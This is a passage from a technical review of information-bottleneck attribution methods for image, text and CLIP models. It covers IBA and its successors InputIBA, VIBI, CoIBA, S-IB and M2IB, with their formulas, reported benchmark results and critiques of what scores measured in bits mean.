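The score measures how much information the noisy features carry about the clean ones, whatever that information concerns, so a score of 3 bits on a monkey's face does not mean that the face supplies 3 bits of evidence for "monkey". At the recommended β, the average information loss on ResNet-50 was 0.098 nats per feature, or about 39,000 nats (57,000 bits) for the whole layer. The class label contains at most about 10 bits. Even if the absolute values in that table are off by a factor of two, nearly all of the total must be either information about something other than the label or overestimation.

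Part of a score in bits can be an overestimate because of the independence assumption. The score is only an upper bound, so a score of 3 bits is compatible with a true value of 1 bit or even 0.

Khakzar and colleagues also tested whether attribution lands on parts of an image that do not affect the prediction. They generated one patch for the class being explained and another for a different class. They optimised the second patch so that adding or removing it did not change the first class's score, whether or not the first patch was present. Over 1,000 images, they compared the attribution on this irrelevant patch with the total attribution, where lower scores are better. IBA scored 0.211, far better than plain gradients (0.835) but worse than Grad-CAM (0.135) and Extremal Perturbations (0.047). Khakzar and colleagues suspect that Grad-CAM's result reflects the low resolution of its maps,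 and this may partly explain IBA's result too.

The 0.211 comes from the last of a ResNet's four stages. At the second stage, which corresponds to the depth Schulz and colleagues chose for ResNet-50, IBA scored 0.311. The second stage's map was finer, but it assigned more attribution to a patch that had no effect on the class score.

### How absolute the scale is

Schulz and colleagues argue that units of bits give attribution an absolute frame of reference, which lets users compare models, images and regions. Their own measurements show how much the numbers depend on β:

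| β | Average information loss per feature | Accuracy of ResNet-50 with the mask |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01/k | 3.174 | 100.0% |
| 0.1/k | 0.525 | 96.3% |
| 1/k | 0.248 | 100.0% |
| 10/k | 0.098 | 98.4% |
| 100/k | 0.019 | 42.7% |

As β rises from 0.01/k to 10/k, the average score falls by a factor of 32, while accuracy stays above 96%. The network is the same in every case, so no single number of bits is the amount it needs. At the end of a successful search, letting one more nat through is worthwhile only if it lowers the cross-entropy by at least β. A score in bits therefore means little unless the value of β is given with it.

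Changing β affects the ranking of regions less than it affects the number of bits. When β rose from 1/k to 10/k, the information loss fell by 60%, but the score in the box test changed only from 0.606 to 0.620. Wang and colleagues saw something similar with M2IB. Values of β that were too small let nearly everything through and values that were too large discarded nearly everything, yet the maps showed similar relative importance. This stability is reassuring for anyone who wants to know which region ranks highest, but it also means that a map rescaled to run from dark to bright can look normal even when almost no information got through.

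In M2IB, the strength of the noise and β also affect each other, so Wang and colleagues searched for a good combination of the two. They usually got better results when the fit and compression terms were similar in size. Choosing settings this way is sensible, but it makes the scale of the scores depend on the tuning.

The choice of layer can change even the ranking. For another X-ray of an enlarged heart, Khakzar and colleagues compared ordinary IBA with a version that keeps only the areas highlighted at several depths of the network. Ordinary IBA highlighted the whole heart region, while the combined map highlighted only its corners. The image and the weights were the same, but a reader would draw different conclusions about the model from the two maps.

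The random noise adds a smaller uncertainty, which redundant objects can increase. Comparisons in bits make most sense between regions or images processed by the same network, with the same layer, β and noise statistics, and preferably over several runs. Comparing two networks is harder because their layers don't correspond exactly and their features have different distributions.

### Visible features and informative features

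Even with all these settings fixed, the term ½λ²r² gives unusual activations a higher score than ordinary ones at the same mask value. The relative difference is larger when the mask lets little through: a feature four standard deviations from its mean scores about 4.6 times as much as one at its mean when λ = 0.9, and about 8 times as much when λ = 0.3. If a conspicuous object produces unusual activations, it will look brighter than an ordinary one at the same mask value, even if it is no more useful for the prediction.

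A recent experiment suggests that visibility can dominate an attribution map. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained small convolutional networks to tell cats from dogs, using 4,800 photographs of each. They prepared three versions of the data. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs, so it helped to predict the class. In the second, it appeared on half of each, so it did not help. The third had no watermarks.

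The networks trained on the first version used the watermark. Their AUROC, the probability of ranking a random dog photograph above a random cat photograph, was 0.92 on similar test images but fell to 0.79 when the watermark was equally common in both classes. Networks trained on the second version scored 0.89 on both kinds of test data. A good attribution method should therefore assign the watermark much more importance in the first group of networks than in the second.

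Clark and colleagues tested five methods. Deconvolution passes activations backwards through the network, Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the photograph, and Gradient SHAP is a related method that uses random samples. The other two were variants of LRP. For each map, they divided the average importance of the watermarked pixels by the average over the whole image, so a result of 1 means that the area received no special attention. The table shows the results for cat photographs with two of the methods:

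| Watermarks in training | Integrated Gradients, watermark present | Integrated Gradients, no watermark | LRP-αβ, watermark present | LRP-αβ, no watermark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mostly on dogs | 1.89 | 1.11 | 2.11 | 1.01 |
| equally on both | 1.72 | 1.03 | 1.77 | 0.99 |
| none | 2.44 | 1.17 | 3.18 | 1.13 |

The highest values came from networks that had never seen a watermark in training. A simple edge detector, which does not use the network, gave 1.79 for the watermarked cat photographs. Across all three groups, the presence of a watermark in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variance in this measure, depending on the method. Whether the watermark had been a useful or useless clue in training explained at most 3%.

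Reversing the colour code, so that high numbers stood for dark pixels, left the pictures and the accuracy almost unchanged. But with Gradient SHAP and one variant of LRP, the watermark now lowered the importance of the area it covered. The same happened with Integrated Gradients for the networks trained on images with watermarks. These methods seem to respond to the size of the numbers that encode a pixel. In a second experiment, with animals and vehicles, four of the five methods gave more importance to the lightness channel of brighter images, regardless of how the network had been trained.

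The high values for networks that had never seen a watermark may not be errors, because an unfamiliar mark can disturb a network's output without being a clue to the class. The tiny difference between the first two groups is harder to explain away. But Clark and colleagues took absolute values before averaging, so their measure would miss a difference in whether the watermark counted for or against a class. They also used one basic type of network with default settings, and did not control how informative the animals were. They accept that informativeness and novelty may contribute to the maps.

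They did not test IBA or any other bottleneck method, so their numbers do not measure how strongly visibility affects a bottleneck map. IBA probably lacks part of the cause. Integrated Gradients multiplies each gradient by the pixel's distance from the blank image, which favours large pixel values. IBA instead measures distance from a feature's usual value, so a reversed colour code should matter much less, though IBA could still favour unusual features.

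The strongest defence of the bottleneck is that its fit term favours features that preserve the prediction, however visible they are. If a watermark does not help the network, replacing it with noise lowers the penalty and leaves the cross-entropy unchanged. The term ½λ²r² strengthens the pressure to remove it. At λ = 0.9, the penalty rises with λ at a rate of 9.9 for a feature at its mean and 24.3 for one four standard deviations away, so reducing λ lowers the penalty faster for the unusual feature. Visibility can exaggerate the score of a feature that survives, but it does not make the search keep a feature that the network does not need.

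The fit term can also select features that carry no information about the class by themselves. For example, a watermark may cover part of the dog, and the network may need to detect the watermark to discount its effect on the dog's fur. Clark and colleagues call such a feature a suppressor. Keeping it in the bottleneck is correct because the prediction depends on it.

The patch experiments of Khakzar and colleagues give the reply some support. Their irrelevant patch was a conspicuous shape on a background of noise, much like a watermark. Integrated Gradients, which appears in both studies, scored 0.534 on it and IBA scored 0.211, where lower is better. In another test, they placed a single patch on the noise and generated explanations for two classes, only one of which the patch affected. They measured how closely the emphasis on the patch in one explanation tracked that in the other, so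 lower is again better. IBA scored 0.295, better than Integrated Gradients at 0.759 but worse than Grad-CAM at 0.050. In their examples, IBA highlighted the patch for both classes. They suggest that methods based on removing features may highlight the only predictive feature in an image, even when it predicts a different class.

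## Bottlenecks on pixels, patches, tokens and during training

IBA's maps are coarse and depend on the chosen layer because of where the method adds noise. Later methods keep the trade-off between fit and compression but apply the mask to pixels, to words or to many layers at once. Others train the network with a restriction in place.

### Moving the mask to the pixels

InputIBA, the method proposed in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information*, puts the mask on the image itself. Its map of a 224 × 224 pixel photograph has 50,176 separate values, while IBA's has 784, one for each position of a 28 × 28 grid.

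IBA does not work directly on pixels because its upper bound is too loose there. InputIBA therefore solves the problem at a deep layer, where the bound is more accurate, then carries the solution back to the pixels.

InputIBA begins with an ordinary IBA search at layer conv4_1 of VGG-16, which yields noisy features that still support the prediction. It then looks for a pixel mask, λ_G, that would produce the same distribution of noisy features when applied to the input image. To find this mask, it adversarially trains a generator and a discriminator for each image. The generator adds noise to the image according to the mask and passes the result through the first layers of the network, while the discriminator learns to distinguish the resulting features from the target features. Training adjusts the mask to make the two sets of features harder to distinguish.

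The final step is a second bottleneck search, this time for a pixel mask Λ, with λ_G as a guide. IBA compares each noisy feature with a distribution that contains nothing about the image. InputIBA compares each noisy pixel with a distribution that already includes some of what λ_G lets through. For a pixel whose value lies r standard deviations from its mean, the penalty is

ln[(1 − λ_G Λ) / (1 − Λ)] + [(1 − Λ)² + r²Λ²(1 − λ_G)²] / [2(1 − λ_G Λ)²] − ½ nats

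The penalty has the same formula as IBA's score for a feature when λ_G = 0, and it falls to zero when λ_G = 1. For a pixel with r = 2 and Λ = 0.9, the penalty is 4.94 bits at λ_G = 0 and 1.05 bits at λ_G = 0.9. The search can therefore keep pixels that correspond to predictive deep features at a small penalty, and it removes most others.

A pixel with a low penalty can now carry a lot of information, so InputIBA draws its map from the mask Λ, and the map is no longer measured in bits. The pixel map also depends on what the deep search kept. If that search kept one of two dogs and replaced the other with noise, the second dog's pixels get a high penalty, and the pixel map will probably omit them too.

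The 2021 experiments used networks that are now mainly of historical interest, but they show the benefit of the finer mask. InputIBA scored 0.476 and IBA 0.356 on the box score that also counts heat outside the box, though part of that lead only reflects InputIBA's sharper heatmaps. Extremal Perturbations and Guided Backpropagation tied for second at 0.421.

InputIBA also did well on tests that involve the network. One was the insertion test, which reverses the deletion test. The tester starts with a blank image, reveals the highest-scored pixels first and records how quickly the class probability rises. InputIBA did best on both insertion and deletion over 2,000 photographs. Integrated Gradients and DeepSHAP also produce pixel-level maps but did poorly on both tests, so fine detail alone does not explain InputIBA's result.

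InputIBA also works on the recurrent network for film reviews. In the example where IBA had marked every word as important, InputIBA highlighted the relevant ones.

InputIBA is slow, taking 24 seconds per photograph on an RTX 3090 graphics card. The paper lists the method's speed and complexity as its main limitations.

### Choosing whole chunks with a second network

Instead of a detailed map with 50,000 values, VIBI (variational information bottleneck for interpretation) returns a few whole pieces of the input. In *Explaining A Black-box By Using A Deep Variational Information Bottleneck Approach*, Bang, Xie and colleagues (2021) sought explanations that contain little information about the input in general but a lot about the model's decision on it.

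*Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) describes how VIBI trains two new models. An explainer selects chunks of the input, such as words or square blocks of pixels, and an approximator is trained to reproduce the original model's decision from those chunks alone, whether or not that decision is correct. VIBI treats the original model as a black box, so it needs no access to the internal layers. Bang and colleagues compared it with other methods on three datasets, using human judgements and numerical measures.

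Because VIBI's explainer and approximator learn together, they can develop a code in which the choice of chunks conveys the decision, regardless of what the chunks contain. If an image of a handwritten digit has 49 chunks and the explainer keeps 4, there are 211,876 possible selections. The selection alone can therefore carry up to 17.7 bits, while identifying one of ten digits takes only 3.3. The explainer could select chunks in the top left for every "3" and in the bottom right for every "8", and the approximator could then predict the digit from their position alone. Its predictions would be perfect, but the chunks would not explain the decision. *A Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution Method* (2023) shows examples of this fault in VIBI. IBA is less prone to it because the masked features are passed through the original frozen network, which has not been trained to use such a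 code.

The size of the chunks also affects the explanation. In the same paper, a rival method explained photographs of ships using either 4 × 4 pixel blocks or single pixels. The blocks concentrated on the background, while the single pixels also picked up details of the hull. Neither version is wrong, but someone who saw only the block version might conclude that the classifier ignores the ship.

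### Scoring words inside a language transformer

VIBI restricts information only at the input, so it cannot show how information moves through a network. Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2020) made this objection in *Inserting Information Bottlenecks for Attribution in Transformers* and put IBA inside BERT, an early language model built as a 12-layer transformer. BERT splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token by a list of numbers. In every layer, an operation called attention mixes information from the other tokens into each token's list.

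The noise, mask and upper bound are the same as in IBA. Each token's list corresponds to the channels at one image position, so summing the scores over the list gives one score per token. Repeating the search after each layer shows how the scores change with depth.

To test the scores, Jiang and colleagues removed the 11% of tokens with the highest scores and measured how far the probability of the target class fell. They ran this test on the original BERT, without a bottleneck. LIME, one of the rival methods, fits a simple model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the text. A larger fall is better:

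| Task | Random | LIME | Integrated Gradients | IBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (opinion in film reviews) | 0.011 | 0.038 | 0.090 | 0.229 |
| MNLI matched (how two sentences relate) | 0.106 | 0.244 | 0.226 | 0.374 |
| MNLI mismatched (same task, other genres) | 0.106 | 0.260 | 0.233 | 0.367 |
| RTE (whether one sentence implies another) | 0.012 | 0.014 | 0.043 | 0.059 |
| AG News (topic of a news item) | 0.008 | 0.033 | 0.036 | 0.029 |

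The paper claims that IBA performs best on all four datasets (counting MNLI as one), but on AG News both competing methods did better at this cut-off. The drops on AG News are all tiny, presumably because a news item contains many words that reveal its topic and BERT can classify it without some of them. IBA's advantage on IMDB and MNLI is much larger.

These figures come from a bottleneck after layer 9. In a separate comparison on 1,000 film reviews, layers 1, 8 and 9 gave the most useful scores, so the IMDB result may slightly overstate IBA's performance because it uses one of the best layers. Jiang and colleagues suggest that layer 1 works because each token still represents mainly its own word. For layers 8 and 9, they cite earlier research in which BERT's answers were almost as good when it stopped there, which suggests that most of the needed information is already present.

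By layer 9, however, attention has mixed the tokens many times. When two sentences contradicted each other, the map highlighted "never" from layer 7 onwards. This shows that the list of numbers at that position held needed information, but some of it may have come from other words. IBA has the same problem with pixels and features in images. In the removal test, deleting the actual words caused a large fall on IMDB, which gives some reassurance about the maps on average, but not about a particular word in a particular map.

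### One mask for many layers

A vision transformer applies the same design to images by cutting a photograph into patches, often of 16 × 16 pixels, and treating each patch as a token. In *Comprehensive Information Bottleneck for Unveiling Universal Attribution to Interpret Vision Transformers*, Hong, Kim and colleagues (2025) ran IBA at different layers of such networks and got conflicting explanations of the same decision. In one photograph, the map from an early layer highlighted a barrel, while maps from two later layers highlighted the top and the bottom of the wheels. The maps differed more when the layers were further apart.

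No single layer gives the best map for every image. Hong and colleagues recorded which layer's map scored best on insertion and deletion for each image, and found that each layer won on roughly the same number of images. Combining the maps from separate searches raised the scores, but only for images that the network classified with high confidence, and it required a full search at every layer.

Their method, CoIBA, searches for one mask to use across a range of layers, from layer 4 to layer 12 in the standard 12-layer model. The mask has a single value per patch and applies it to all channels, because the same channel represents different things in different layers. At the first layer in the range, CoIBA mixes each patch's features with noise, as IBA does. Each later layer in the range computes its features from the previous layer's noisy result, and CoIBA mixes them with fresh noise in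 the same proportion.

If a patch's mask value is 0 and the prediction stays the same, the network does not need that patch's features at any of these layers. IBA guarantees this for only one layer. The stronger guarantee still does not apply to the patch's pixels, because attention in the layers before the range may already have copied information from one patch to another.

A separate penalty for each layer would require a separate β for each. Hong and colleagues avoid this by penalising only the information that passes at the first masked layer:

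maximise I(Z_L;Y) − β I(R₁;Z₁)

Here R₁ and Z₁ are the clean and noisy features at the first masked layer, Z_L are the noisy features at the last one, and Y is the class. The paper argues that I(R₁;Z₁) is at least as large as the average information passed between neighbouring layers, because noise accumulates from layer to layer. This is plausible, but the general rules of information theory guarantee only that later layers hold no more information about R₁ than Z₁ does. Neighbouring layers can also share information about the noise, which these rules do not limit. In the paper's own test on one type of vision transformer, the simpler objective produced better maps than a sum of separate penalties.

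On 6,000 ImageNet photographs with the standard model, ViT-B, CoIBA improved the insertion score from IBA's 59.1 to 62.6 and the deletion score, where lower is better, from 17.2 to 13.0. The strongest competing method designed for transformers reached 60.4 and 15.8. CoIBA also scored best on images with low confidence, where combining separate maps had not helped.

The supplement to *Comprehensive Information Bottleneck for Unveiling Universal Attribution to Interpret Vision Transformers* reports more mixed results. On FunnyBirds, a set of artificial bird images with known parts, CoIBA scored 89.8 overall and IBA 80.8. Almost all of the difference comes from contrastivity, one of the three components, which tests whether a method assigns the parts of different birds in one image to the right classes. CoIBA scored 98.2 on it and IBA 71.7. This improves on a known weakness of IBA, which had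 also highlighted the same patch for two different classes in the tests with generated patches. But IBA scored slightly higher on completeness, which includes checks of whether the highlighted parts are enough for the prediction.

Which method agreed better with hand-drawn boxes depended on the model. On ViT-B, IBA scored 0.297 and CoIBA 0.248. On DeiT-B, a similar network with different training, CoIBA scored higher, with 0.269 to IBA's 0.235.

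CoIBA is also sensitive to β. With β = 1, the masked ViT-B kept the right answer on 98.8% of the images that it had classified correctly without the mask. With β = 10, this fell to 15.2%. The main text gives 1 as the chosen value, but the supplement's list of settings gives 10. At β = 1, the masked network also gave the right answer on 88.8% of the images that it had misclassified without the mask. As with IBA, a map made for the correct label therefore does not explain the mistake.

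The extra layers cost almost nothing. Hong and colleagues measured 0.062 seconds per map on ViT-B, compared with 0.060 for IBA.

### Training a classifier to be easier to explain

VIBI trains additional models but, like the other methods above, does not change the classifier's weights. A bottleneck present during training changes the weights, so any map made afterwards describes the altered model. That model may use similar evidence to an ordinary model trained on the same images, but this needs checking.

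Murphy (2026), in *From independent patches to coordinated attention*, points out that a bottleneck inserted after training tests a network under noise that was absent during training, so its behaviour may not reflect how it normally works. Training the network with the bottleneck in place removes this mismatch.

Alemi and colleagues, who built the first deep networks of this kind in 2016, wanted mainly to reduce overfitting and make classifiers harder to fool with deliberately altered images. Explanation became the aim in later work. For example, *Interpretability with full complexity by constraining feature information* (2022) uses *Distributed IB*, which encodes each input feature separately and penalizes the model for the information it uses about each one. Varying the penalty produces a series of models that use anywhere from a great deal of information to hardly any, and shows which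 features the models still use as the penalty rises.

Shu (2025), in *Spatial Information Bottleneck for Interpretable Image Classification*, tries to concentrate a classifier's evidence in one part of the image. The method, S-IB, needs class labels but no boxes, outlines or named concepts. It starts from the gradient

R = ∇ₓ ½‖p‖²

where p is the list of class probabilities and x the image. The quantity ½‖p‖² is ½ when the classifier gives one class a probability of 1, and smaller the more evenly it spreads the probability. R therefore shows which pixels would change the classifier's confidence most if they changed slightly.

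During training, S-IB turns R into a soft mask. It averages the gradient over the colour channels, takes the absolute value and gives the most weight to the top fifth of the pixels. Then it averages the result over windows of 31 × 31 pixels, which joins scattered pixels into areas, and applies the threshold again. The mask has no learned parameters and divides both the image and the gradient into a foreground and a background.

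Two extra terms in the training loss use this division. One encourages images with similar foregrounds to have similar gradients there. The other penalises variation of the gradient in the background, so that changes in those pixels affect the output less. After training, S-IB discards the mask and both terms. The classifier then runs at its normal speed, and users can apply Grad-CAM or any other explanation method to it.

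"Foreground" here means only the area the classifier is already sensitive to. If a classifier recognises trains by their tracks, the mask will tend to keep the tracks, and further training could strengthen that reliance. S-IB also does not measure anything in bits. Shu describes it as "an optimization bias, not classical IB", because the foreground term measures statistical dependence between images and gradients rather than estimating mutual information.

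Shu trained four types of network on five datasets: CIFAR-100, ImageNet, and collections of bird, pet and dog images. In all 20 combinations, accuracy was higher than with ordinary training from the same starting point, by 0.30 to 2.52 percentage points. Some comparisons lack repeated runs, so the smallest gains could be chance, but it is hard to dismiss gains in all 20 combinations as chance.

The evidence for better explanations is weaker. With ResNet-50 on the three animal collections, overlap with the boxes rose by about one percentage point for Grad-CAM and by only 0.03 for Integrated Gradients. Average insertion scores improved in all 12 combinations of network and animal collection, but average deletion scores, where lower is better, got worse in 9 of them. On dog photographs, DenseNet-121's insertion score with Grad-CAM rose from 63.1 to 79.8, but its deletion score also rose, from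 8.5 to 12.8.

The rise in both scores suggests that the retrained network gives the class a higher probability when any part of the image is missing. More accurate maps alone should have raised the insertion score and lowered the deletion score. A control experiment on the birds fits this reading. S-IB raised ResNet-50's average insertion score by 10.7 points, and a version with random masks raised it by 3.2. The choice of mask clearly matters, but part of the gain does not depend on finding the right area.

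The method also relies on images having a background to suppress. On the pet photographs, where ResNet-50's mask kept 87% of the pixels, the deletion score got worse for all six explanation methods and for the gradient R. S-IB makes training take about 2.4 times as long and use twice as much memory.

### Limiting what image patches can exchange

Murphy restricted communication between patches instead of information about the image. In a vision transformer, only attention passes information from one patch to another. Murphy put a bottleneck on every attention head, the unit that performs one such exchange. The model in this experiment, ViT-Tiny, has 12 blocks with 3 heads each, which makes 36 bottlenecks.

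Each bottleneck takes the update that a head is about to add to a patch, converts it into a noisy code and decodes the code back into an update. The training loss is

L = cross-entropy + β × (sum of all KL terms)

where each KL term measures how far the code for one update lies from a fixed normal distribution, and so limits the information in the update from above. If an update tells the patch nothing new, its term can fall to zero. With a very large β the patches work alone, and the network averages their separate conclusions. With β = 0 they can exchange as much as they like.

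Murphy trained a separate model for each β on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Without attention, the network classified 69.2% of the validation images correctly, compared with 78.2% for the unmodified ViT-Tiny, so most of the accuracy requires no exchange of information between patches. Exchanging about one nat for every ten patches raised accuracy by 1 to 2 percentage points, and exchanging about one nat per patch raised it by roughly 2 more. Even with β = 0, accuracy was as much as one percentage point below that of the unmodified network, so the bottlenecks themselves have a small effect.

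Adding up the KL terms for each patch gives a heatmap in which the bright patches received a lot of information from elsewhere. A patch could be dark even if it shows a dog's face clearly enough to identify the class by itself.

The strictest models are simple enough to study one head at a time. At β = 10, only one of the 36 heads was active, and 99% of patches received an update of less than 0.5 nats. After looking at the patches with the largest updates, Murphy suspected that this head marks repeated patterns. To test this, Murphy pasted 4, 16 or 64 copies of each of 1,024 patches elsewhere in its image. The head's code shifted further as the number of copies increased. Models trained from two other random starting points also had a head that seemed to respond to repetition. The number of nats identified which head to study, but Murphy had to look at examples and alter images to find out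 what it signalled.

It is uncertain how much this reveals about an ordinary vision transformer. Heads similar to the repetition head appeared at β = 4 and β = 1, but the resemblance was weaker. When Murphy compared all four active heads at β = 4 with the fourteen at β = 1, few pairs were strongly alike. A restricted model that is a poor guide to a slightly less restricted one is unlikely to be a good guide to an unrestricted one. Murphy presents the series as a way to study how communication develops and acknowledges that training a new model for every β is expensive.

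All these methods take their target from a class label or from the model's own output, and none of them uses a caption or an anatomical outline:

| Method | Location of the bottleneck | Target | Extra data needed | Model that the result describes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InputIBA | pixels or word representations, guided by a deep layer | chosen class | sample inputs for means and variances | original |
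| VIBI | chunks of the input | the model's own decision | inputs with the model's outputs, to train the explainer | original, through an imitation |
| IBA in BERT | one layer, scored per token | chosen class | means and variances of the features | original |
| CoIBA | a range of layers, one value per patch | chosen class | means and variances of the features | original |
| S-IB | gradient at the pixels, during training | class label | labelled training set | retrained |
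| Attention bottlenecks | output of every attention head, during training | class label | labelled training set | newly trained for each β |

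## Using a caption as the target: the multi-modal bottleneck (M2IB)

IBA and its visual successors preserve a class label or a classifier's decision. CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million image-text pairs, outputs neither. Its image encoder and text encoder each convert their input into an embedding, a list of numbers. Both lists have the same length, so CLIP can compare an image with a text by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

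Wang and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a bear and the text "This is a picture of a bear". With a classifier, an IBA search could preserve the class "bear". CLIP receives both the photograph and the text as inputs, and its only output is their similarity. M2IB therefore uses the text as the target for the image and the image as the target for the text. If the text describes the image, a good encoding of the image should contain information about the text, and vice versa.

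M2IB has one objective for each half of the pair, and both are to be maximised:

F_image = I(Z_image; E_text) − β_image I(Z_image; X_image)

F_text = I(Z_text; E_image) − β_text I(Z_text; X_text)

X is the original input, Z is its noisy features at one layer of its encoder, and E is the final embedding of the other input. The first objective produces a heatmap over the image, and the second produces a score for each text token.

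Wang and colleagues stress that M2IB needs no ground-truth labels, so people can use it to audit a model when they have only paired data. But the map depends on the caption, which somebody still has to supply. If the caption does not match the image, M2IB still produces a map. Huang and colleagues set out to solve this problem with TIB.

### From mutual information to cosine similarity

M2IB blends every feature with noise, much as IBA does:

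Z = λf + σ(1 − λ)ε

Here f is the feature's value, λ its mask value, and ε a random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The user chooses the noise variance σ², which is the same for all features. M2IB therefore skips IBA's first step, which is to measure the mean and variance of each feature.

For the compression term, Wang and colleagues use the same upper bound as IBA. They replace the unknown distribution of Z with a standard normal distribution and penalize the KL divergence of the noisy features from it.

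The fit term requires p(e|z), the probability of the caption's embedding e given the noisy image features z, which is intractable. Wang and colleagues replace it with a normal distribution q(e|z) that has variance 1 in every direction and is centred on g(z), the embedding that the remaining layers of the image encoder compute from the noisy features. The closer g(z) lies to the caption's embedding, the higher the value of q. For embeddings with K numbers,

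log q(e|z) = −½‖e − g‖² − (K/2) ln 2π

The last part is a constant. M2IB scales both embeddings to length 1, so the squared distance simplifies:

‖e − g‖² = ‖e‖² + ‖g‖² − 2e·g = 2 − 2 cos(e, g)

−½‖e − g‖² = cos(e, g) − 1

For example, if e = (1, 0) and g = (0.6, 0.8), the squared distance is 0.16 + 0.64 = 0.8. Minus half of that is −0.4, which equals the cosine similarity minus 1 (0.6 − 1). Wang and colleagues describe the log density as proportional to the cosine similarity. Strictly, the two differ by a constant, but this does not change which mask is best.

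For one image and one caption, the search therefore maximises

average over the noise of cos(e, g(z)) − β KL( p(z|x) ‖ N(0, I) )

where N(0, I) is the standard normal reference. For the text mask, e is the image's embedding and g(z) comes from the noisy text features.

The derivation starts from mutual information, but the resulting fit term is hard to interpret as an amount of information. With a single pair, the caption's embedding is fixed, so there is no uncertainty about it to reduce. The variance of 1 in q is also a free choice. A variance of 0.1 would multiply the cosine similarity by 10, which has the same effect on the search as dividing β by 10.

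IBA's cross-entropy compares the chosen class with all the others, so a feature that supports "dog" and "wolf" equally does little to lower it. M2IB's fit term, the cosine similarity, uses only one caption. A feature that makes the image more similar to "a dog" and to "a wolf" by the same amount therefore improves the fit, although it would not help CLIP choose between them. An M2IB map shows what makes an image similar to a caption, which may differ from what makes that caption a better match than another.

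### The score of a closed mask

The penalty for one feature follows from the formula for the KL divergence between two normal distributions:

score = −ln[σ(1 − λ)] + ½[σ²(1 − λ)² + λ²f²] − ½ nats

When λ = 0, the mask is fully closed and Z contains only noise. The true mutual information is then zero, and IBA's score is zero too because its noise has the same distribution as its reference. M2IB's score is

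½(σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

which is zero only if σ² = 1. Wang and colleagues tried three noise variances:

| Noise variance σ² | Score of a feature with a fully closed mask |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 bits |
| 0.1 | 1.01 bits |
| 0.01 | 2.61 bits |

The extra amount is the same for every feature and every image. Rescaling the finished map so that its lowest value becomes black removes it. For variances below 1, a closed mask still has the lowest possible penalty. But the number of bits no longer means what it does in IBA, because a location can have a large score even when none of its information gets through. In the M2IB tuning experiments, a variance of 1 gave or tied for the best result on both image sets and both text sets, so the main tests probably avoided this problem.

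Even with a variance of 1, the fixed reference affects the scores, because M2IB measures how far a feature lies from zero, whereas IBA measures the distance from the feature's own average. Suppose a feature has the value 3 in every image and so carries no information about any particular one. With λ = 0.5 and σ² = 1, M2IB gives it 2.08 bits, whereas IBA would give 0.46 bits to a feature at its average, whatever that average is.

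The noise may also be the wrong size for a feature. If the feature's values normally vary between −0.2 and 0.2, replacing them with noise of variance 1 sends the later layers numbers far outside the usual range. This disruption may lower the similarity to the caption even if the feature contained nothing useful, which would favor keeping the feature. IBA matches its noise to each feature to avoid this.

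### One photograph with two captions

For a photograph with a dog on the left and a bicycle on the right, M2IB makes separate maps for the captions "a dog" and "a bicycle".

To make the first map, M2IB runs the text encoder on "a dog" without noise and stores the embedding. It runs the image encoder up to the chosen layer, stores the features and places a mask over them. It then optimises the mask following IBA's Per-Sample method. At each step, the remaining layers turn noisy copies of the features into embeddings, and M2IB compares each one with the stored text embedding. The optimiser then adjusts the mask to raise the average similarity and lower the penalty. After the last step, M2IB turns the scores into a heatmap as IBA does.

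Only the stored text embedding changes for the second map. The photograph, its features, the weights and the penalty formula stay the same, so any difference between the maps comes from the caption, apart from random variation.

A simplified encoder shows why the bright area moves. Suppose that its embedding points along one axis if only the dog gets through and along a second axis, at right angles to the first, if only the bicycle does. If both get through, it points halfway between them, and if neither does, noise makes the similarity zero on average. Suppose also that each object adds 0.2 to the penalty after multiplying by β. The table shows the similarity minus the penalty, and includes a third caption whose embedding lies halfway between the two axes:

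| Features that pass | "a dog" | "a bicycle" | "a dog beside a bicycle" |
|---|---|---|---|
| both objects | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.60 |
| dog | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.51 |
| bicycle | −0.20 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best mask keeps the dog for "a dog", the bicycle for "a bicycle" and both for the third caption. Real embeddings are less tidy, but Wang and colleagues show an image where the highlighted area changes with the caption in this way. A visual bottleneck with a fixed target would give the same map for every caption.

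Blocking the bicycle raises the similarity between the photograph and the caption "a dog" from 0.71 to 1, so the bicycle was reducing it. The bicycle is dark in the map, but so is any empty patch of sky that has no effect on the similarity. A reader cannot tell from the map which dark areas counted against the caption.

The map is also coarse. The version of CLIP that Wang and colleagues tested, ViT-B/32, divides a 224 × 224 pixel image into 32 × 32 pixel patches, so the heatmap has 49 values, compared with 784 for IBA on VGG-16. In their tuning experiments, the best layer of the image encoder was the tenth of 12 (layer 9, counting from 0). At that depth, some of the information in a bright patch may have come from elsewhere in the image, just as a token in BERT may contain information from other tokens.

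### No link between words and patches

M2IB can produce both a heatmap over the photograph and scores for the words of "a dog beside a bicycle". Even if both objects are bright and both nouns have high scores, this does not show that CLIP connected the word "dog" with the animal. M2IB optimises the image mask against the embedding of the complete caption, and the text mask against the embedding of the complete image. Neither search uses the other's mask, and neither objective has a term linking a particular word to a particular patch.

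Two imaginary models show what the separate maps miss. The numbers are the contributions of each combination of word and image region to the similarity:

| | Model A, dog region | Model A, bicycle region | Model B, dog region | Model B, bicycle region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| word "dog" | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| word "bicycle" | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

Model A matches the words to the correct regions, and model B swaps them. In both models, each word and each region contributes 0.4 in total, so a method that reports only one score per word and one per region could not tell the models apart.

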